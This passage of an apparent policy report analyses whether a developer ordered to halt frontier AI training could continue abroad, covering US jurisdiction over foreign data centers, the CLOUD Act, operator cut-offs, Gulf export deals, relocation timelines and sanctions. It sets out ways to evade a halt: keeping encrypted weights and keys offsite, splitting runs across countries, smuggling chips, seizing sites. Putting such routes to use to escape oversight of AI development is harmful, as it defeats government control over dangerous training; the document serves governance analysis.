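| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country's own (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies therefore run fewer than one project in five, but theirs tend to be the larger ones. Another firm estimates that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Richardson and colleagues add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, or about 22 points, and calculate that the US government may have legal authority over about 76 percent of the total. For AI data centers, the figure is up to 80 percent.

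The biggest weakness of the 76 percent figure is that it counts none of the unknown operators as American. Among projects with a known operator, American companies have about 75 percent of the value. If the same share held for the rest, the global figure would be nearly 90 percent. But the rest may well differ, since many are still plans with no named operator.

Investment is also a rough stand-in for compute, because a dollar buys different amounts of compute in different countries and large buyers get discounts. The search question may have skewed the sample toward government projects and partnerships with big companies. The data end before the presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025 and before ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia, so they miss some of the sites that would matter most to a halted developer today.

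An American operator doesn't always control the computing, either. Equinix, one company on the list, mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. It could shut off a tenant's electricity but would have trouble picking out one training run among the tenant's jobs.

Even if the 76 percent figure is right, the remaining quarter of the world's capacity is far more than one halted project needs. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Much of that capacity may be taken or unsuitable for training, but a developer evading a halt needs only one willing operator. The US government's power over American operators would make the search harder and push the developer toward sites where only the chips are American. Every AI project for which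 the study found chip information used US-designed chips.

### A demand for data is not an order to stop

The best-known American law on foreign data centers is the CLOUD Act, which grew out of the Microsoft email case. The US government obtained a warrant in December 2013, and Microsoft found that the emails were on a server in Dublin. According to Midpage's *United States v. Microsoft Corp*, two judges refused to cancel the warrant for those emails, and one held the company in contempt, before Microsoft won its appeal.

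Congress passed the act on March 23, 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) then told the Court in a motion that it had obtained a new warrant under the act and that nothing remained to decide.

The new provision in the U.S. Code requires a cloud provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" communications and customer records in its possession, custody or control, wherever they are stored. With the right warrant or order, the US government could use it to get billing records that reveal a training run in Abu Dhabi, and perhaps a copy of the weights. But the provision does not require the company to end a customer's job, so the company could comply fully while the run continued on the same machines.

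The power to demand data and the power to order a shutdown also have different weaknesses. A customer can make a demand for data nearly useless by encrypting its files and keeping the keys, since S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* explains that encryption leaves data unreadable to anyone without authorization. Encryption does not prevent an operator from turning off the machines. But a stop order is of little use until the government knows which machines to stop, so investigators might need to use the CLOUD Act first.

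The government would need another legal basis to make an operator stop a run abroad. It could use export license conditions or an is-informed letter, subject to the limits already described. A halt statute that expressly covered operators and their foreign sites would be a much clearer basis.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, restrict access for those who break the rules. They compare these companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had only begun to set up record-keeping for foreign customers, and enforcement remained a proposal.

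In the Microsoft case, the government took more than four years to get a warrant that the company no longer opposed. An interrupted training run could finish in a fraction of that time, so a halt statute would have to make operators comply at once, even if they meant to challenge the order in court.

### When operators have cut customers off

On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-biggest oil refinery, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara. A few days later Microsoft cut off Nayara employees' access to their Outlook email and Teams messages. Nayara sued in Delhi and complained that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

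The Delhi High Court gave Microsoft notice of the case on a Monday. Microsoft restored the service two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that Microsoft said it was still talking to the European Union about keeping the service going. The interruption lasted about eight days.

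Microsoft's home state had ordered nothing, so the company was apparently following the law of a place where it does a lot of business. That is encouraging for a home state trying to enforce a halt, because an operator may also obey governments other than its own. But a court case in the customer's country led Microsoft to restore the service within days, before the court had to rule. Microsoft would have found it harder to stop complying with a US order backed by criminal penalties. Conflicting orders from two such governments would be a separate problem.

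Nayara turned to an Indian email provider, Rediff, which got its staff communicating again but could not recover the old messages from Microsoft's cloud. Similarly, if the operator held the only copy of a developer's saved weights, a cut-off would prevent the developer from resuming its training run on another cluster, so a careful developer would keep a copy elsewhere.

Operators also cut off whole groups of customers. In December 2026 Bitdeer, a cloud company based in Singapore, blocked internet addresses in the countries under a US arms embargo from its AI computing service. Bitdeer said it did this to comply with US export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules*. Customers can easily get around such a block by connecting through another country. Bitdeer also tightened its identity checks on all customers. These checks are more relevant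 to a halted US developer, which would not be connecting from an embargoed country.

No government in these cases made an operator end a customer's training run against the customer's will. Amazon's role in the June 2026 order comes closest, but Amazon revoked access to the models because Anthropic asked it to. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had earlier taken his concerns about the model to the US Treasury secretary. So an operator may alert a government before receiving any order itself.

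### What the Gulf agreements ask of operators

The United States can settle some questions of control in advance when a country wants American chips. Most Gulf states need a license for them, and Washington has used that requirement to set conditions. Transformer reported in late 2024 that G42, the Emirati company now leading the Abu Dhabi consortium, had promised to cut ties with Chinese suppliers and to refuse business from any company on the US export control list. At the time, Microsoft was still waiting for licenses to ship some components for its $1.5 billion deal with G42. Saudi Arabia was reportedly limiting its dealings with Chinese firms for similar reasons.

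The Commerce Department had also opened its Validated End User program to data centers. Foreign sites that meet security standards and win approval can get chips more easily. Approval could also depend on inspections, regular reports and promises from the host government.

The later agreements build on the same bargain. When the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that American companies would operate its data centers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is about the size of the cluster ByteDance reportedly wanted in Malaysia.

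These conditions aim to keep chips and models away from China. They control who supplies the site, who may use it and how secure its equipment must be, but they don't give the U.S. government the power to stop an approved American customer's training run. Export licenses are confidential, so an individual license could grant that power without the public knowing.

G42's promise about listed companies might still help. If the US government listed a company that the halted developer's founders had set up abroad, G42 would have to turn that company away or break its promise. The penalty for breaking it would probably be losing future chips, which would hurt G42 because it is still building, but would not stop the run.

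A stop clause would be more useful at the sites that G42 and Humain run themselves than at the hypothetical developer's site, where Washington can already give orders to the hyperscaler. It could require the operator to suspend a named customer within hours of a notice from the Commerce Department, and the host government could promise not to interfere. The best time for Washington to ask for the clause is before a large shipment of chips, since the host has less reason to agree once they are installed. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher interviewed by Transformer, argued that the more compute is abroad, the less influence a government has over how people use it.

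### How the host state can answer

A host government that dislikes this arrangement can try to replace the American operator with a local one. Alberta is courting American cloud companies for its planned data centers, but its technology minister, Nate Glubish, told an energy conference in June 2026 that they were "just the domino to get the trend going". According to Hogg, Glubish ultimately wants Canadians to own and run the computing, so that the CLOUD Act does not apply to it. A few days later, the order to Anthropic gave the province another reason to want this. One investor in Calgary expected the order to discourage very large training sites outside the United States, because Washington could bar the use of any model trained there.

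The European Union and France are using government contracts to favor operators outside American jurisdiction. A recent EU purchase of cloud services scored bidders on their legal and operational independence, according to ICLE, an American think tank critical of the policy. The purchase was worth up to €180 million over six years, a small fraction of the Malaysian cluster's price. Rules about sensitive government data also do little to stop a private developer from renting an American company's chips in Paris.

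The US government is resisting even these measures. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats in November 2026 to defend the CLOUD Act and to oppose French certification rules and a draft EU law that could keep US companies out of some government contracts (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access*). The aim is to protect American business, but each contract an American operator keeps also leaves another site within reach of US law.

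A data center with a local owner can still depend on foreign technology. Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom have partnered on a "sovereign" AI cloud that has a German operator but relies on American chips. American companies also sell sovereignty packages, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these often change the form of a country's dependence on those companies without ending it.

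If an American operator tried to stop a run that the host country wanted to continue, a faster option for the host would be to seize the building and disconnect it from headquarters. The host might not need to confiscate anything, since a court could put a temporary administrator in charge of the local company, as a French court did in the *Fruehauf* case in 1965.

The machines would not be easy to use without the operator's passwords, management software and technicians. But the halted developer could supply much of the expertise, because its engineers already know the training code and may have run large clusters themselves. If they also had the encryption keys and a recent copy of the weights, a seized site could probably resume the run after some delay. The host country would then have trouble getting replacement chips, and other foreign companies might hesitate to build there. Its government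 would accept those consequences only if it wanted this one project very badly.

The third answer is to choose a different supplier. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) mapped the data centers of three American and three Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. Countries that imported more from the United States or China tended to host more data centers run by that country's companies. Countries with a history of conflict with one of the two were much less likely to host its companies, even after allowing for trade. The researchers think host governments choose their suppliers strategically, though the pattern can't prove what any government intended.

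TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that officials in Africa were negotiating with Huawei to adapt existing data centers for Chinese chips. A data center with a Chinese operator and Chinese chips would be largely out of the US government's reach. But a host country that switched to one would mostly be exchanging American influence for Chinese influence, because China's intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with the state, including abroad.

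Brookings (2026) recommends a middle course in which countries buy from several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let them move work between systems. That would protect a hospital or a ministry from a sudden cut-off like Nayara's. It would also make it easier for a developer to move a halted run to another operator after the first one obeyed a stop order.

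## How long would it take to move a frontier training project?

How long a training project is interrupted depends on which parts of it have to move. Files, people and contracts can move in parallel, so a halted developer loses about as much time as the slowest step takes. If the developer has already rented chips abroad, the slowest step may be transferring the files. If it ships its own servers, the slowest step is probably finding a building with enough electricity.

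### Weights, data and code

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that in about 27 minutes. To resume training exactly where it stopped, the developer also needs a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages per weight, which the training program uses to calculate its next adjustment. In a common setup, these add 12 bytes per weight, bringing the full saved state to 14 terabytes, which takes a little over three hours to send over the same connection.

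The training data are usually larger. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to Huang and Lin's Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. By June the engineers were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the new model's weights. Malaysia's government began checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

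The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months. For 80 terabytes, that suggests a connection of only about 100 megabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would have taken 18 hours. The 80 terabytes is far more likely to be the total than the contents of each drive, because the largest hard drives then on sale held less than 40 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took it to be the contents of each drive, which would make 4.8 petabytes in all and require 44 days even at 10 gigabits per second.

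Preparation took longer than the journey. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard to make later. The company had used the same data center the year before, through a Singaporean subsidiary. This time the data center asked it to work through a Malaysian company, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors.

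A halted developer could skip much of this, since it was already using its data and code when the order arrived. But it might have to switch to a different kind of chip. Google trains on chips of its own design and Amazon builds data centers around its Trainium chips, whereas the largest known foreign site uses Nvidia's. Adapting and testing the training software for another kind of chip could take weeks or months, unless the developer already used both kinds.

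### People

Few people need to visit a rented cluster, as the Malaysian trip showed, and a small team could be abroad within days. Settling there takes longer. In Britain, for example, a new company normally waits up to eight weeks for permission to sponsor foreign workers, and each worker then waits about three weeks for a visa, so the first arrivals could start work after about 11 weeks.

Most American employees can resign with two weeks' notice or none, but senior staff in London often have to give three months. Families slow a move further, because partners need jobs and children need school places. Many researchers would rather change employers than move abroad. A reasonable guess is that moving several dozen people would take two to four months, and that moving most of a company with thousands of employees, which no frontier developer has tried, would take a year or more.

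### How many chips it takes to finish

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them together perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. With 10,000 chips the same run takes almost ten months.

| Time allowed | H100s needed for 10²⁶ operations | H100s needed for 10²⁵ operations |
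|---|---|---|
| One week | 418,000 | 42,000 |
| 30 days | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 90 days | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| One year | 8,000 | 800 |

The right-hand column also applies to a developer that had finished nine-tenths of a 10²⁶ run when the order came.

Frontier models may need less compute than outsiders assumed. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training, and many of the models used "considerably less". Another user replied that the statement does not rule out higher compute for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

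Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If a frontier model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 H100s can train it in about three months. A LessWrong post concludes that clusters nobody monitors may already be large enough to be dangerous. These compute totals normally leave out experiments and failed runs, so a developer starting from nothing would need much more, but a halted developer has already done that work.

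### Where the chips are

About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries. The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

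Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same speed. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of that country's total. That implies about 2 million in China, 20 million worldwide, and 3.6 million outside the United States and China. These figures are rough because the percentages and the smuggling estimate cover different periods. But even if countries outside the United States and China have half as much capacity as this suggests, a run on 100,000 H100s would use less than 6 percent of it.

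According to Epoch AI's directory, the largest known site by a wide margin is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI. The Malaysian site in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* has about 40 percent as much compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* covers the Abu Dhabi campus, where Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to be running in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site that uses Huawei's own chips. The last column below assumes that one run uses the whole site, again at 40 percent of its speed.

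| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 2 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | 5 days |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 253,000 | 12 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 36 days |

These sizes are estimates, mostly from satellite pictures and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the true power capacity within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80 percent of the time. The sites also grow quickly, so comparisons between them change. In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger at 7 percent of the size of Colossus 2, but it is less than 6 percent based on the newer figures in the table.

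Much of this capacity already has a user. OpenAI, for example, will use the Abu Dhabi site. Epoch AI could not identify who owns the chips at Nusajaya, and there is no public count of how many foreign chips are free in a given week. Operators of big clusters usually sign up tenants before they buy the chips, so a chip is probably free only if its tenant has gone bankrupt, is late or is willing to sublet.

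Leases do change hands, however. Huang and Lin report that a Beijing company took over 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company. With eight H100s each, those servers would need six months to perform 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a halted developer with plenty of money could try to outbid many smaller users. That would be easier if the developer could use their clusters without joining them into one.

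### Shipping the developer's own servers

Shipping the hardware is the easy part of a physical move. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 12,500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or roughly 1,600 tonnes, not counting the network equipment. At 100 tonnes per aircraft, that is 16 cargo flights. Technicians would probably need several weeks to disconnect and pack everything. Reinstalling it could take about three months, the time Epoch AI allows for fitting out a finished building at Horinger with AI servers. The move would therefore take about four to six months if the developer could get the export licenses and had a suitable building waiting.

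Such a building is hard to find, because few owners would leave one empty in case a relocating developer wanted it. The first buildings at Nusajaya needed 50 megawatts for 34,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimate that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, leaving a 150-megawatt building empty for a year would cost its owner about $750 million.

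Starting from bare land takes far longer. Very large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which reports Epoch AI's data. Abu Dhabi is one of the fastest places in the world for such projects. Builders there began clearing land in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they needed about 18 months to get the first 200 megawatts ready. A similar data center in nearby Ajman is more than a year late.

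The best-known exception is Colossus 1, also in Memphis, where the company then called xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in 122 days. xAI used an existing factory and brought in mobile gas turbines for power. A developer could try the same abroad, but xAI had a friendly local government, chips on order and nobody trying to stop it.

Without export licenses, the developer would have to rely on smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies about 17,000 a month, if nearly all of them reached China after the American controls began in October 2022. At that rate, all smugglers combined would need about six months to move the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 implies just over a year, and its high estimate of 1.6 million implies two and a half months. Redwood Research says that large developers track their chips carefully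 and that the government already watches them closely, so smugglers would have more trouble with one famous cluster than with many small purchases.

### The Bitcoin miners who left China

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers race to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. Provinces shut down mining sites over the following weeks. Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 46 percent in April to zero in July. The American share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent.

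Most of that rise came from Chinese machines shutting down. In April, American miners already had 31 percent of the mining power outside China, so their share would have nearly doubled once the Chinese machines were off, even if nobody had shipped any. Bitcoin's total mining power is a better guide to how fast the industry moved. It fell by about half between mid-May and early July and returned to its old peak around December. Even this makes the move look faster than it was, because miners were also installing new machines. These figures suggest that a good part of a very large industry moved in about six months, while some of its machines stood idle for the whole period.

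The Cambridge figures also show China's share back at 22 percent in September. Miners can't rebuild a fifth of a global industry in a month, so many in China had probably never stopped. The researchers infer location from the internet addresses of miners who work with a few large pools, and miners can disguise their addresses. An AI developer that quietly kept training at home would find it harder to hide, because a large AI cluster has known owners and a conspicuous building. Even so, any estimate of how much computing has moved abroad should include a check for what is still running at home.

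Mining machines are much easier to move than AI clusters. A typical machine of that time weighed about 14 kilograms and worked alone, needing only electricity, cool air and an internet connection, which could be slow. Its owner could put it in a shed or a shipping container and start earning the same day. Losing half of a shipment did not reduce what the other half earned.

AI training uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and one bad connection can stall the whole run. Technicians therefore have to rebuild a fast network and large storage systems at the new site before the chips can do useful work. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, weighs well over a tonne, draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

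The miners' government also wanted them gone and did not pursue their machines abroad, whereas a state enforcing a halt order would try to stop the shipment. The six months the miners took is therefore closer to a minimum than a forecast for a physical move of comparable scale.

### Three timelines

If the hypothetical developer had leased 20,000 H100s abroad before the order and already kept its data there, it could copy the latest saved state, test the software and resume within hours, or perhaps a week if something broke. If it started arranging capacity only after the order, it would need to find an operator, agree on terms and payment, and move its data. For 5,000 chips, that would probably take between one month, if another tenant gave up a lease, and six months, if the operator had to wait for new machines. A developer that shipped 100,000 of its own H100s would wait longest to resume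 training but would then have the most compute.

| Situation | Pause before training resumes | Time for 10²⁵ more operations | Time for 10²⁶ more operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s arranged beforehand | Hours to a week | 15 days | 5 months |
| 5,000 H100s found after the order | One to six months | 2 months | 19 months |
| 100,000 H100s shipped to a ready building | Four to six months | 3 days | 1 month |
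| 100,000 H100s shipped to a new building | One to four years | 3 days | 1 month |

The pause ranges are judgments based on the few cases above, and the chip counts are only examples, but even big errors in both would not close the gap between the first row and the others. A developer with foreign capacity ready could finish the last tenth of a 10²⁶ run about three weeks after the order. In the other cases, the home state would have at least a few months to find the project and put pressure on whoever was helping it.

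A government that wants that extra time would have to limit foreign capacity before it issues any order. The Biden administration had a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, according to Redwood Research, but the government has since rescinded it. The rule would have been far too loose for this purpose, since a developer with a million chips could have kept 500,000 abroad.

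### Splitting the run and needing less compute

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a large training run needed its chips in one place. If that is no longer true, a developer could rent ten clusters of 10,000 chips in different countries, which should be much easier to find than one cluster of 100,000. Losing one lease would then reduce training speed by a tenth.

Distance matters because groups of chips usually have to exchange data after every training step. Each group processes different data with its own copy of the model, and the groups then average their adjustments. For the trillion-weight model, each group has to send about two terabytes per step. That takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, while the computation might take 20 seconds, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

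In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group takes hundreds of steps on its own before the groups average their results. Five hundred steps of 20 seconds take 2.8 hours, so a 27-minute exchange after every 500 steps would lengthen the run by 16 percent, or less if the chips kept working during the transfer. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a ten-billion-weight model across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, and the method may work less well at a much larger scale.

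A Chinese test network that links 40 cities is supposed to reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl sells data center services, and it cites no frontier model trained that way. A government could also provide fast dedicated fiber between cities more easily than a fugitive developer could rent it. For now, splitting a run across a handful of sites seems plausible, though it would slow training somewhat. Using several sites could shorten the search for chips from months to weeks.

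A developer that has more time can benefit from better algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). At that rate, a run that once took 10,000 H100s almost ten months would take them about five weeks after two years of progress. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms. A halted project would benefit only if it learned of the improvements, which researchers elsewhere might publish. The improvements would help its next model more than an interrupted run, because switching methods partway through a run is risky.

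### Measurements that would narrow the ranges

The most useful missing figure is how much foreign computing capacity a new customer could get within 30 days. Data center operators know this, but outsiders see only buildings and chip shipments. A home state that made operators report large training runs could ask for their spare capacity in the same reports. Knowing how full the data centers are in a few large locations, such as Nusajaya, would answer much of the question.

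A government would also want to know how far along each large run was. Developers track a measure called pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't cover the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants, so inspectors would need separate figures for that.

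To find out how much training across sites slows a run, someone would have to do a run of at least 10²⁵ operations over ordinary long-distance connections and publish the loss in speed. The time needed to restart is easier to measure, because developers already move jobs between data centers for commercial reasons. For instance, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic arranged to use Colossus 2 from June 2026. Anthropic could use its logs to count the days between getting access and running the first large job at full speed.

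## What can a government do to a developer that has already moved?

A developer that moves abroad rarely leaves its home country completely, because its founders, investors and customers usually keep some ties there. In 2026 China used such ties to reverse the sale of Manus, a startup that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. The case is the clearest test so far of what a government can do to an AI company that has moved, although the dispute was about who owned the company, and Manus had no large training run for Beijing to halt.

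### From Beijing to Singapore and back

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, built the early version of the AI agent Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A Singapore company followed around 2023. The founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, released the agent in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment. Gordon (2026) writes in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that the US Treasury reportedly looked into that investment because American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. Gordon suggests it may have wanted to satisfy American regulators and get access to Nvidia chips, so it may have moved more to escape American rules than Chinese ones.

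On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Ten days later, China's commerce ministry said it would check the sale against laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing. It questioned them and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China,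 FT Says* (2026) summarizes. They could still travel within the country, The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal ban. The difference probably meant little to Xiao and Ji, who could not go home either way. A foreign ministry spokesman said he had no information about the restriction, according to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

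On April 27 the NDRC prohibited the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. China had never before used its 2021 security review rules to order a completed deal reversed, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta maintained that the sale was lawful but did not contest the order, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026).

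Manus's early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, then planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told users it would delete some data created since the day of the sale, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). By early September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It raised more than $500 million in October and had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

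China also seems to have used the founders' freedom to travel as a reward. According to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the travel restriction and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore.

### What gave Beijing its hold

China's legal claim rested on Manus's Chinese origins. The country's foreign investment law covers investment in China by foreigners "directly or indirectly". Chambers, writing from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, infers that the NDRC treated Meta's purchase of a Singapore company as indirect investment in a Chinese project. Courts cannot review such a decision. The NDRC may have chosen this law because its other options were weaker. China's list of restricted technology exports does not specifically cover AI agents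 or language models, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), and O'Melveny adds that export rules could not have undone a sale.

In 1982 the European Communities rejected a similar American claim that technology stays under the law of the country it came from. Singapore raised no such objection. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's intervention had broken no local law, according to Caixin Global's *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

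Still, Beijing needed more than a legal claim to make an American company give up a business in Singapore. Its most direct leverage was over the founders, who went to China when it summoned them. It also had some leverage over Meta. A Brussels lawyer told Wu, Chen and Baptista that the move to Singapore made the order harder to enforce, but that Beijing could pursue Meta's assets in China. Although China blocks Meta's apps, Chinese companies that advertise on them to foreigners provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024.

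Manus probably still had affiliated companies in China, though accounts differ. Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese entity. But TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) found two affiliated Beijing companies still active in April, and in October 可杨 (2026), in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投*, named one of them, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, as Manus's parent. Some Chinese shareholders from before the sale were also willing to take Manus back, so Beijing did not have to find a buyer.

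Morgan Lewis concludes that China can enforce such an order only to the extent that ties to China remain. If Xiao and Ji had declined the invitation, Beijing would have had to rely mainly on its power over Meta. A developer whose founders had no family or property in China, and whose buyer earned nothing there, could probably have ignored the order. Its founders would have had to stop visiting China, and perhaps avoid countries that might hand them over.

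The reversal was also incomplete. By the time of the order, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, according to Gordon. Meta could return the shares and delete files, but its engineers would still know what they had learned in four months. A government that wanted to stop a training run would face a worse version of this problem, since one hidden copy of the weights would be enough to continue the run. It would also have to act faster. More than eight months passed between the sale of Manus and its return to independence, and a developer with chips ready abroad could finish an interrupted run in much less time.

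### Three American tools

The United States has more leverage than China did, because so many foreign companies depend on American chips, software and banks. It has three main ways to cut off a developer that has moved.

| | Entity List | Blocking sanctions | Secondary sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Suppliers need a license to send the developer items covered by the EAR | Banks freeze the developer's assets, and Americans may not deal with it | Foreigners who help the developer risk losing access to American banks, or having their own assets frozen |
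| Who must obey | Anyone in the world who handles those items | American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies and everyone in the United States | Foreign banks and suppliers have no general duty to obey, but may lose American business |
| Speed | Days or weeks, because several departments vote | The same day, once the president has signed an order | The threat can take effect the same day, but penalties take longer |
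| Required finding | Specific facts suggesting a significant risk to national security or foreign policy | A national emergency over a foreign threat, and a target that fits the president's order | Usually, significant dealings with the target or material support for it |

The Entity List works best against a developer that still needs to buy hardware. For most listed companies, the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary American laptops, and officials usually refuse the licenses. But the list does not freeze bank accounts or forbid anyone to work for the developer. It also usually doesn't cover rented compute. If the hypothetical developer re-registered in the Gulf and BIS listed it, the American hyperscaler could probably keep running the developer's jobs there unless BIS also sent a letter or changed its rules.

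Blocking sanctions would end that lease. The hyperscaler is an American company, so it could no longer sell the developer anything, and American banks would have to freeze any of the developer's money that reached them. The ban also covers any company of which the developer owns half or more, so the developer couldn't avoid it by setting up a new subsidiary. American employees would have to stop working for the developer even if they lived in London, and a deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Their British colleagues could legally stay, though the developer might struggle to pay them through any bank that deals in dollars.

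Secondary sanctions target suppliers and banks with no American connection, such as a Malaysian operator that already has its chips and takes payment in ringgit. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Over the following months several large Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, although the Chinese government opposed the sanctions. The threat is much weaker against a bank that does no business in dollars or a supplier already under US sanctions.

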